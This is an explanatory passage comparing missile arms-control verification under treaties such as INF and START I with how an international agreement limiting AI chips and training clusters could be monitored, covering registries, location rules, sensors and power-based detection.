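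Inspecting privately owned facilities has some precedent. The missiles belonged to governments, but the IAEA inspects many commercial nuclear plants. When those inspections were being negotiated, countries without nuclear weapons feared that their industries would suffer, so the nuclear powers offered to open their own commercial plants too. The United States and China could similarly offer to allow inspections of their cloud companies.

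Civilian use is a bigger difference between missiles and chips. Under the INF Treaty, possessing a banned missile after the deadline was itself a violation, so inspectors didn't need to establish its purpose. Owning a chip is legal almost everywhere, and the same chip may be used to answer customers' questions and, later that day, to train a forbidden model. Daley places AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank may hold beer or a biological weapon.

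The stock of chips also changes much faster than the stock of missiles did. The Soviet Union had destroyed all 654 of its SS-20s by May 1991, so inspectors had fewer to track each year. Chip sales keep growing, and owners replace hardware within a few years, so a chip registry will need more work every year unless the agreement also limits production.

Rules on location suit chips better than they suited mobile missiles, whose military value lay in being hard to find. START I let either side suspend most of the monitoring in a crisis so that it could disperse its missiles. Cloud companies gain nothing from moving servers around the country, so rules that keep chips in known buildings would disrupt their business very little. Governments might still worry that an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk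 for their missile bases.

Satellites are less important for monitoring chips than they were for silos. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an AI agreement: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They list satellite images only as a supplement, partly because they want to verify what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

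Unlike a mobile missile, which is still a weapon while hidden, a chip is useless until it is installed and powered. To use 10,000 H100s together, a cheat has to install them in a building with about 14 MW of IT power. Monitors who missed a large diversion in transit therefore get a second chance to detect it by looking for the building. They lose that chance if the agreement covers clusters as small as 16 H100s, because clusters that small don't use enough power to stand out.
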